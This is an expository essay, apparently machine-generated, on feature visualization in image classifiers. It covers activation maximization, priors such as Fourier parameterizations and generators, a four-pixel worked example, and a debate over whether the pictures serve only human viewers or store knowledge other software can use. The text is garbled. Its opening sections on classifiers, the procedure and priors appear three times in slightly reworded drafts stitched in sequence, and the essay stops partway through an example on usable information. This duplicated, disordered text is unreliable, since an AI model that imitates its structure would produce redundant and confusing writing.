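# Feature Visualizations: Aids for Human Viewers or Knowledge a Machine Can Use

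## How a feature visualization is made

A feature visualization is an image computed to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. The technique dates from 2009, and most work on it concerns networks that classify photographs. Researchers use the images to study what a network has learned, but they disagree about whether an image is useful only once a person has looked at it and said what it shows, or whether it carries part of the network's knowledge in a form that other software can use.

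### Classifiers, units and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class name. The picture goes in as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. In most of the work below, the classifier chooses among the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by stored weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

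To set the network's weights, a training program feeds it a labeled photograph, measures how far the output is from the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for a million or more photographs. After that the weights stay fixed.

A neuron is one of those sums, and its activation is the value it takes for a given picture. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, so a channel might have high activations wherever the picture contains fur. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in the nine convolutional layers of Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, and channels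 in late layers to objects or their parts. A "unit" is whatever part of the network someone chooses to visualize: a neuron, a channel, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or the output for one class.

### The procedure

Activation maximization is the procedure that produces the image. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The procedure searches for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

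where "arg max" means the image that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty, large for the kinds of image that the researcher wants to rule out, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The search starts from an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network, computes a(x), and then works backward through the layers to get the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the activation. It adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image, corrects for the penalty, and repeats the process with the altered image. Training uses the same backward calculation to change the network's weights instead of the images.

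*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gave a recipe that many later papers copied. It runs for 2,560 steps, and nobody has to look at the images while it runs. At each step, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, crops off the padding, and then computes the gradient.

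The network computes a raw score for each of the 1,000 classes, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A visualization of a class output can maximize either the score or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the raw score because an optimizer can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that maximizing the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the picture may then miss what distinguishes a hartebeest.

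### Why the image needs a prior

Without a penalty or random shifts, the procedure produces an image close to static. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image made this way for the "bell pepper" output of a standard ImageNet classifier. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, although it looks like colored noise to a person. The optimization succeeded as measured by a(x), so the image's only failing is that people can't recognize what it shows.

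The noise arises partly because training corrects the weights on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the images gradient ascent can produce. Olah and colleagues traced another part of it to layers that shrink the image. These layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which build up step by step, though the researchers said they did not fully understand the effect. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with small, deliberate changes that change a classifier's answer.

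Researchers use a prior, a constraint that keeps the image from turning into noise. Every prior adds information to the image that did not come from the unit.

The simplest priors favor smooth images. A total-variation penalty increases with the differences between neighboring pixels, and blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove noise, but they also remove real edges.

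Random transformations, such as shifting the image by a few pixels, remove the effect of noise patterns tuned to exact pixel positions but not the effect of an eye or a wheel. Only patterns that still work after the image moves accumulate over thousands of steps.

A Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as separate pixels. The program rescales the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy in ordinary images, then adjusts the image in those coordinates. This changes the resulting picture even though the formula being maximized stays the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains that the search has many possible end points, and a change of coordinates alters how likely it is to reach each one. Olah and colleagues were unsure whether this counts as a prior or only makes the search faster. I am inclined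 to call it a prior, since their version also uses color correlations measured on the training photographs.

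## How a feature visualization is made

A feature visualization is an image that a computer calculates so that a chosen part of a neural network responds strongly to it. The technique dates from 2009, and most work on it concerns networks that classify photographs. Researchers use the images to study what a network has learned. Some think an image does nothing until a person looks at it and says what it shows, while others think it carries part of the network's knowledge in a form that other software can use.

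### Classifiers, units and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class name. The picture goes in as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. In most of the work below, the possible classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The classifier computes its answer in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

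Training sets the network's weights. A training program feeds the network a labeled photograph, measures how far the output is from the label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for a million or more photographs. The weights stay fixed after training.

A neuron is one of those sums, and its activation is the value it takes for a given picture. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, so one channel might have high activations wherever the picture contains fur. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in the nine convolutional layers of Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple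 textures, and channels in late layers to objects or their parts. A "unit" is whatever part of the network someone chooses to visualize: a neuron, a channel, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or the output for one class.

### The procedure

Activation maximization is the procedure that produces the image. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The procedure searches for

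x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where "arg max" means the image that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty, large for the kinds of image that the researcher wants to rule out, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The search starts from random noise. The program runs the noise through the network, reads off a(x), and then works backward through the layers to get the gradient, which measures how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the activation. It adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image, corrects for the penalty, and repeats the process with the new image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same backward calculation to change the weights instead of the images.

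*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gave a recipe that later papers still follow. It runs for 2,560 steps without needing anyone to look at the image. At each step, the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, crops off the padding, and then computes the gradient.

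A visualization of a class can maximize either the class's raw score or its probability. The network computes a raw score for each of the 1,000 classes, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximized the raw score, because an optimizer can raise a probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. But according to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), maximizing the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike, and the picture may then miss whatever distinguishes a hartebeest.

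### Why the image needs a prior

With no penalty and no random shifts, the procedure produces an image close to static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows such an image for the "bell pepper" output of a standard ImageNet classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, although a person sees colored noise. The optimization has succeeded as measured by a(x), and the image fails only in being unrecognizable to people.

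The noise arises partly because training corrects the weights only on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the images that gradient ascent can reach. Olah and colleagues traced some of it to layers that shrink the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they said they did not fully understand the effect. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly and deliberately to change a classifier's answer.

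Researchers add a prior, a constraint that keeps the image from turning into noise. Every prior also adds information that does not come from the unit being visualized.

The simplest priors favor smooth images. A total-variation penalty increases with the differences between neighboring pixels, and blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove noise but also weaken real edges.

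The random transformations in the 2017 recipe shift and rotate the image. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions loses its effect when the image moves slightly, but an eye or a wheel keeps its effect. Over thousands of steps, the image builds up mostly patterns that keep their effect when moved.

A Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as separate pixels. The program rescales the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy, and takes its steps in those coordinates. This changes the picture even though the formula stays the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) offers the explanation that the search has many possible end points, and a change of coordinates alters how likely it is to reach each one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version regularizes the image or only speeds up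 the search. Their version does use outside information, since they measured how colors vary together in the training photographs and built that into the coordinates.

The strongest prior is a second network, a generator trained to turn a short code into a realistic image. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) optimized this code instead of the pixels, so the search could reach only images that the generator can produce. The results look far more like photographs, but it is much harder to tell which parts of the picture come from the generator and which from the network being studied.

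Human judgment affects a feature visualization before the final image is made, through the choice of settings. In the generator work, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for the penalty weight, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They could not have relied on activation to make that choice, because they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was.

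Later methods change the prior again. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2017 recipe fails on newer, deeper networks. Its method fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural images. DeepInversion, a method for synthesizing training images, takes its prior from statistics that the network stored during training.

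### A four-pixel example

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how unit and prior mix. Take a picture of four gray pixels in a row, where 0 is mid-gray, positive numbers are brighter and negative numbers darker. Let the unit be a plain weighted sum:

a(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄

Brightness in the first and third pixels raises the activation, brightness in the fourth lowers it, and the second makes no difference.

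The gradient of such a unit is its list of weights, (3, 0, 2, −1), whatever the current image. If we start from the noise (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2) and take steps of size 0.1 with no penalty, the image is (3.1, 0.3, 1.8, −0.8) after ten steps and (30.1, 0.3, 19.8, −9.8) after a hundred. There is no best image, because the contrast keeps growing with more steps. The second pixel still holds its starting noise.

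If we add a penalty on extreme values, ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²), with λ = 1, the best image is (3, 0, 2, −1), which is the weights themselves. At that image, changing any pixel slightly would change the activation and the penalty by equal amounts. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) notes that the optimal image for any first-layer unit is likewise proportional to the unit's weights when the overall size of the input is fixed. The penalty, which is the prior here, determines only the contrast, which would halve if λ doubled, and the mid-gray of the second pixel, where any other value would have given the same activation.

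Adding a smoothness penalty to the first penalty changes the image more. If the smoothness penalty is half the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels, the best image becomes (2, 1, 1, 0). The unit has no weight on the second pixel, but that pixel is now fairly bright because brightness has spread from its neighbor. The fourth pixel, which the unit alone would have made dark, is mid-gray. A viewer would see brightness fading from left to right and might well conclude that the unit detects this fade.

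The mistake would not be apparent from the activation. The activation drops from 14 to 8, but much of that drop comes from lost contrast. When both images are scaled to the same overall size, the smooth image still produces 87 percent of the other's activation.

Some properties of a feature visualization can come from the method used to make it rather than from the unit. For example, *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes a penalty on pixel values meant "to promote dark backgrounds", so a dark background in those pictures is no evidence about the unit.

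## How a feature visualization is made

A feature visualization is an image computed to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. The technique dates from 2009, and most work on it concerns networks that classify photographs. Researchers use the images to study what a network has learned. Some think an image is useful only after a person looks at it and says what it shows, while others think it contains part of the network's knowledge in a form that other software can use.

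### Classifiers, units and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a class name. In most of the work below, the possible classes are the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The picture goes in as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The classifier processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by stored weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero.

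A training program sets the network's weights. It feeds the network a labeled photograph, measures how far the output is from the label, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with a million or more photographs. After that, the weights stay fixed.

A neuron is one of those sums, and its activation is its value for a given picture. In a convolutional network, the usual design for image classifiers in the 2010s, a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. The neurons that share a set of weights form a channel, so a channel might have high activations wherever the picture contains fur. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* counts more than 5,000 channels in the nine convolutional layers of Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. Channels tend to respond to edges and simple textures in early layers and to objects or their parts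 in late layers. A "unit" is whatever part of the network someone chooses to visualize: a neuron, a channel, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons) or the output for one class.

### The procedure

Activation maximization is the procedure that produces the image. Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The procedure searches for

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where "arg max" means the image that makes the bracket as large as possible. R(x) is a penalty, large for the kinds of image that the researcher wants to rule out, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

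The search starts from random noise. The program runs the noise through the network, reads a(x), and works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise the activation. It adds a small multiple of that gradient to the image, corrects for the penalty, and repeats the process with the altered image. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Training uses the same backward calculation, but to adjust the weights instead of the images.

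*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gave a procedure that later papers still follow. It runs for 2,560 steps, and nobody has to look at anything while it runs. At each step the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels, crops the padding off, and then computes the gradient.

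For a class output, one must also choose whether to maximize the raw score or the probability. The network computes a raw score for each of the 1,000 classes, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximized the raw score, because an optimizer can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of the other classes. But Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that maximizing the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and the picture may then miss whatever distinguishes a hartebeest.

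### Why the image needs a prior

Without a penalty or random shifts, the procedure produces something close to static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows such an image for the "bell pepper" output of a standard ImageNet classifier. The optimization succeeded as measured by a(x), and the network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees colored noise.

The noise arises partly because training corrects the weights on photographs, which are a tiny fraction of the images that gradient ascent can reach. Olah and colleagues traced another part of it to layers that shrink the image, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They added that they did not fully understand the effect. The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered slightly and deliberately to change a classifier's answer.

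Researchers therefore add a prior, a constraint that keeps the image from turning into noise. Every prior adds information that did not come from the unit.

The simplest priors favor smooth images. A total-variation penalty increases with the differences between neighboring pixels, and blurring the image a little at every step has a similar effect. Both methods remove noise but also weaken real edges.

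The random transformations in the 2017 recipe, which shift and rotate the image, help suppress noise patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. Such a pattern loses its effect when the image moves slightly, while an eye or a wheel keeps its effect. Over thousands of steps, the image builds up mostly patterns that still have an effect after being moved.

A Fourier parameterization describes the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as separate pixels. The program rescales the waves so that coarse and fine ones carry equal energy, and takes its steps in those coordinates. This changes the resulting picture even though the formula stays the same. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) suggests that the search has many possible end points, and that a change of coordinates alters how likely it is to reach each one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their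 version constrains the image or merely speeds up the search. Their version does bring in outside information, because they measured how colors vary together in the training photographs and built that into the coordinates.

The strongest prior is a second network. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) took a generator, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image, and optimized the code instead of the pixels. This limits the search to images the generator can produce. The results look far more like photographs, but it is much harder to tell which parts of the image come from which network.

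People influence the process at this stage, before any finished image exists. In the generator work, Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings for the penalty weight, the step size and the number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognizable it was, so they could not have relied on activation to choose the settings.

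Later methods change the prior again. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2017 recipe fails on newer, deeper networks. Its method holds the strength of each wave at its average in natural images. DeepInversion, which synthesizes training images, takes part of its prior from statistics the network stored during training.

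### A four-pixel example

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how unit and prior mix. Take a picture of four gray pixels in a row, where 0 is mid-gray, positive numbers are brighter and negative numbers darker. Let the unit be a plain weighted sum:

a(x) = 3x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃ − x₄

Brightness in the first and third pixels raises the activation, brightness in the fourth lowers it, and the second makes no difference.

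The gradient of such a unit is its list of weights, (3, 0, 2, −1), whatever the current image. If we start from the noise (0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2) and take steps of size 0.1 with no penalty, the image is (3.1, 0.3, 1.8, −0.8) after ten steps and (30.1, 0.3, 19.8, −9.8) after a hundred. The contrast keeps growing, so there is no best image, and the second pixel still holds its starting noise because its weight is 0.

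If we now add a penalty on extreme values, ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²), with λ = 1, the best image is (3, 0, 2, −1), the same as the unit's weights. At these values, the push from the unit and the pull from the penalty cancel at every pixel. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) held the overall size of the input constant instead, and noted in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the best image for a first-layer unit is proportional to its weights. The penalty determines only the contrast, which would halve if λ doubled, and the mid-gray of the second pixel, whose value doesn't affect the activation.

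A smoothness penalty changes the image more. If we keep the first penalty and add half the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels, the best image becomes (2, 1, 1, 0). The second pixel is brighter than mid-gray, although the unit has no weight on it, because brightness has spread from its neighbor. The fourth pixel, which the unit alone would have made dark, is mid-gray. Someone looking at this picture would see brightness fading from left to right and might well conclude that the unit detects that pattern.

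The mistake would not be apparent from the activation. The activation drops from 14 to 8, but much of the drop comes from lost contrast. When both images are scaled to the same overall size, the smooth one still reaches 87 percent of the other's activation.

Full-sized pictures have the same problem. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) penalizes pixel values "to promote dark backgrounds", so a dark background in one of its pictures is not evidence about the unit.

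### Peaks and samples

The bracket a(x) − λR(x) can also be read as the logarithm of a product, exp(a(x)) times exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as a prior, a probability distribution over images before the unit is considered, and the first favors images that activate the unit. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) builds a method on this idea by combining a model of what images look like with a recognition network. Each step moves the image a little toward a generic realistic picture and a little toward higher confidence in the chosen class, and adds some random noise. Older methods are special cases. Using no prior treats all images as equally likely, and penalizing squared pixel values amounts to using a bell curve around mid-gray as the prior.

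Most feature visualization methods leave out the noise, so they climb to a peak of the combined distribution instead of drawing a sample from it. In the four-pixel case with the first penalty, the distribution is a bell curve around (3, 0, 2, −1). Repeated samples would show the second pixel bright as often as dark, a sign that the unit ignores it, whereas the single peak image shows that pixel as mid-gray.

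Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that with many pixels, the peak can be very different from a typical sample. With the same bell curve, a typical sample of a 224 by 224 color image, which has 150,528 values, would lie about 388 standard deviations from the peak. They also argue that the peak image blends what the unit responds to with what the penalty favors. We can separate the two when there are four pixels and we know the weights, but for a deep network we have no known answer to compare against.

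One can test a prior by keeping it fixed and changing the network, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes plus 1,000 altered copies. For the altered copies, they shuffled the quarters of each photograph in the first set, swapped the color channels in the second, and blurred the photographs in the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and often normal-looking pictures for the ordinary ones. So layout, color and sharpness came at least partly from the classifier. But image quality fell as the classifier's design became less like that of the network used to train the generator, which suggests that the prior suits some networks better than others.

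### From 2009 to the present

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximization in 2009 on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images, and were surprised that different random starts mostly led to the same pattern. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier in 2013. In 2015, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* combined several new priors to get more recognizable images. The same year, *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, presented the variant that became known as DeepDream. DeepDream starts from a photograph instead of noise and raises the activations of a whole layer at once, which strengthens whatever the layer already responds to. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike, which raises the bird-related activations further, and after enough rounds a detailed bird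 appears. Methods using generators followed in 2016, and in 2017 Olah and colleagues combined the Fourier parameterization with random transformations and published visualizations of every channel in GoogLeNet.

Researchers still use the 2017 method. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it to visualize directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse". Other recent work applies it to the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. *SALVE* (2025) does this for image classifiers, and *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does it for diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators.

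### Natural examples

A much simpler way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations. These are the unit's natural examples. Because they are real photographs, they need no prior to make them look natural.

Photographs often show several things together, so if a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates a unit, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. Nguyen and colleagues argued that a synthetic image can help, because if the optimization adds grass, the unit probably responds to grass. But their generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, so it could have added the grass itself. *Inceptionism* has a more convincing example, in which images optimized for "dumbbell" came out with a muscular arm attached. The prior could not have added the arm,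 because it only made the image statistics resemble those of natural images, for instance by correlating neighboring pixels.

Olah and colleagues wanted both optimized images and examples from a dataset. They argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely tends to appear with the cause. But it usually gives one extreme image, while a dataset shows variety, including pictures that activate the unit only moderately. They used both to study one GoogLeNet channel. A single optimized image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences among them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the channel detected fur texture instead. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and one was a spoon whose color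 and texture resembled dog fur. People made the first guess and revised it, using images the software had produced and photographs it had ranked.

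## Two claims: pictures for people, or stored knowledge

In the dog-fur example, software produced the pictures and people described them, first as the top of a dog's head and later as fur texture. The dispute is about what the pictures contained before anyone described them.

### Pictures that need a person

The fullest argument that feature visualizations need a human reader comes from the humanities. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, argues that a viewer interprets something that software has already interpreted twice. First, the method reduces the network's spaces of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which nobody can imagine, to something people can see. Then the prior makes the method show what a unit responds to in terms of natural images, even if the unit has learned something that matches no natural image. Offert calls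 such internal states "non-concepts" because people can describe them only in terms of things they are not.

The part about priors is the stronger of the two. A typical color picture has far more pixel values than GoogLeNet has channels, so the picture itself has plenty of dimensions. But it leaves out all the other units, which is why Offert recommends showing many images instead of one.

Offert and Bell later took the argument further, holding that the easier a feature visualization is to read, the less it represents the network. The noise that appears without a prior may be the closest available picture of what a unit has learned, but people can't make sense of it, and each constraint that makes it readable also moves it away from the network's own way of representing images. They therefore describe feature visualizations as illustrations that researchers have forced into legibility. In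 their view, a feature visualization is not a trace of the network in the way a photograph is a trace of the light that reached the film, and it makes sense only when a viewer interprets it.

Offert and Bell's own examples are less one-sided. They visualized class outputs of an ImageNet classifier and picked out some odd-looking results by hand. The picture for "fence" suggested people behind the fence, and some of the 1,300 training photographs for that class did show people confined behind fences. The picture for "sunglasses" contained landscapes reflected in the lenses, and the training photographs had those too, though Offert and Bell had at first wrongly taken the landscapes for deserts. The pictures carried facts about the training photographs, but the viewers had to check the photographs to separate those facts from what they had imagined.

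An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers generally keep changes to their methods that make the pictures easier to understand. Readable pictures from a method selected this way are poor evidence that the network's units are readable. The essay concludes that feature visualization can suggest hypotheses about a unit but can't confirm them.

Researchers who develop feature visualization methods describe human understanding as the goal. *Feature Visualization* opens with the need to make neural networks interpretable to humans, and ends with the hope that the technique, combined with other tools, will help humans understand these systems. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) still aim for pictures that people can understand, and they ran a user study to check whether their method produces them.

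These arguments support two claims of quite different strength: the strong claim that a picture has no content until someone reads it, and the weak claim that only people have used such pictures so far. Offert and Bell come closest to the strong claim. The 2017 article supports neither, since it states what its technique is for and makes no claim about what else could use the pictures.

The fact that feature visualizations were made for people doesn't settle whether machines can use them. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) makes this point about charts, whose design rules come from six decades of research on human perception. Charts designed for people may serve machines badly, but that doesn't mean every visual representation would. Researchers likewise tuned the priors used in feature visualization for human eyes, so a program that gets little from today's pictures might get more from pictures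 made with a different prior, or with none.

A single program that benefits from a feature visualization would refute the weak version. The strong version is harder to refute, because its defenders can reply that the program's designers read the picture when they decided what the program's output would mean. If the defenders instead accept that a program can read a picture, they are claiming only that what a picture conveys depends on its reader, and someone who thinks that pictures store knowledge can agree with that.

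### Pictures that store knowledge

The opposing argument starts from how the picture is made. Training computes the weights from the data, and activation maximization computes the picture from the weights, so different data would usually have produced a different picture. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, got cut-up objects from shuffled photographs. The picture depends on the data whether or not anyone looks at it, much as the width of a tree's rings depends on past rainfall even if nobody cuts the tree down.

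A network's weights can hold a lot of information about its training data. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained small classifiers on 500 images each, one to separate animals from vehicles and another to separate odd from even digits. They recovered many of the training images from the weights alone. Their method relies on a theoretical result that, after long training, the weights of certain simple networks approach a weighted sum of gradients, with one term for each training image closest to the boundary between the two classes. The method searches for a set of images that would satisfy this equation. Images far from the boundary contribute nothing to the sum, so the method can't recover them.

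Activation maximization extracts much less of the training data. Haim and colleagues note that its pictures resemble the training data in content but rarely reproduce a particular example. Still, *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) includes activation maximization among the methods for reconstructing training data.

One of Offert's examples supports this side of the dispute better than it supports Offert's. Yahoo released a classifier for pornographic images but not its training photographs. Gabriel Goh, a machine learning researcher, used the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues to produce images that the classifier rated least pornographic, and got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh inferred that Yahoo had probably used such scenes as its negative examples. If so, the pictures revealed something about a dataset that outsiders could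 not see. The evidence is weak, though, because what the generator had learned about images also shaped the pictures, and Goh could not check the guess against the data.

*Dream Distillation* (Bhardwaj, Suda and Marculescu, 2019) explicitly claims that feature visualizations store knowledge. The researchers computed synthetic images from a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The images were often hard to make out, with distorted animal faces, wheels, and stripes where one would expect a cat, but the researchers wrote that they "do contain key features" the network had learned. *EdgeAI* (2019) also describes the images as a way to transfer relevant knowledge about the real data to a new network without using that data.

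The clearest evidence against the strong version comes from images that people would misread. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, assigned each CIFAR-10 photograph a random new class. They changed the pixels very slightly, until a trained classifier put the photograph in the new class, and then labeled it with that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on these images correctly classified 63.3 percent of normal, correctly labeled test photographs. Guessing would give 10 percent, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3 percent.

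One could object that the changes also introduced a little of what people see in the new class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they assigned the new classes by a fixed rule, so that every photograph of one class received the same wrong label. Anything visible to people now consistently indicated the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7 percent right.

These images are not feature visualizations, since each began as a real photograph and nobody was trying to show what a unit responds to. But the useful part of each image came from optimization against a network, and the new network used it without a person interpreting it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of this experiment, describes such features as useful for predicting labels although humans can't recognize them, and asks whether we would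 use them in our own categories if we could. Ilyas and colleagues also criticize the priors used in visualization, arguing that priors that make a picture meaningful to people hide predictive features that the network uses. Offert and Bell make a similar argument, but they treat the unreadable picture as empty for its viewer, while for Ilyas and colleagues it contains something the viewer can't see.

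### The upper limit

Information theory sets a limit on how much a picture can store. Write D for the training data, W for the weights and P for the picture. The mutual information I(D; P) measures how much P would reduce uncertainty about D, on average, for a reader with unlimited computing power. If the prior and the random starting image are independent of the training data, then

I(D; P) ≤ I(D; W)

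This is a case of the data processing inequality, which holds that processing something cannot increase the information it carries about its source. Anyone who has the weights can produce the picture by running activation maximization, so the picture can't contain any information about the data that the weights don't.

A single picture usually holds far less information than a network's weights. The network that Bhardwaj and colleagues used has 8.9 million weights, which take up about 36 million bytes at the usual four bytes each. A CIFAR-sized picture takes up 3,072 bytes, so it cannot hold more information than that.

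The condition about the prior often fails. The color correlations and the generators in the previous section both came from photographs, and *VITAL* goes further. For a class output, it collects the activations that real photographs of the class produce in several layers, then adjusts the picture until its activations have a similar distribution. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a tenth of the real CIFAR-10 photographs through their network, grouped the activations into clusters, and used each cluster's average and main directions of variation as targets for the synthetic images. If C is whatever the prior or target took from data, the limit becomes I(D; P) ≤ I(D; W, C). A picture made this way could contain facts about the data that the weights lack, and it would be wrong to credit those facts to the network.

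The inequality also gives only a maximum. It is compatible with a picture that holds nothing at all about the data.

Even a large amount of mutual information might be of no use to anyone. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a real reader without the key learns almost nothing. So if the storage claim means only that mutual information is above zero, it is almost certainly true of feature visualizations but not very interesting, since it would be just as true of an encrypted copy of the weights.

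### Information that a reader can use

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a specified one. Let V be the set of prediction rules that a class of readers is able to use, let X be the picture, and let Y be whatever the reader is trying to predict. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any rule in V achieves without the picture, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The loss on one prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the reader gave the correct answer. The loss is zero if the reader was certain of the right answer, one bit if p was one half, and large if the reader was confident in a wrong answer. If V contains every possible rule, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

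Suppose half the units in a network respond to dogs and half to cars. For each unit, software computes a two-pixel picture in which each pixel is either bright or dark. The two pixels match in 90 percent of the pictures for dog units and differ in 90 percent of the pictures for car units. Each pixel alone is bright half the time for both kinds of unit. The reader has to give a probability that the unit responds to dogs.

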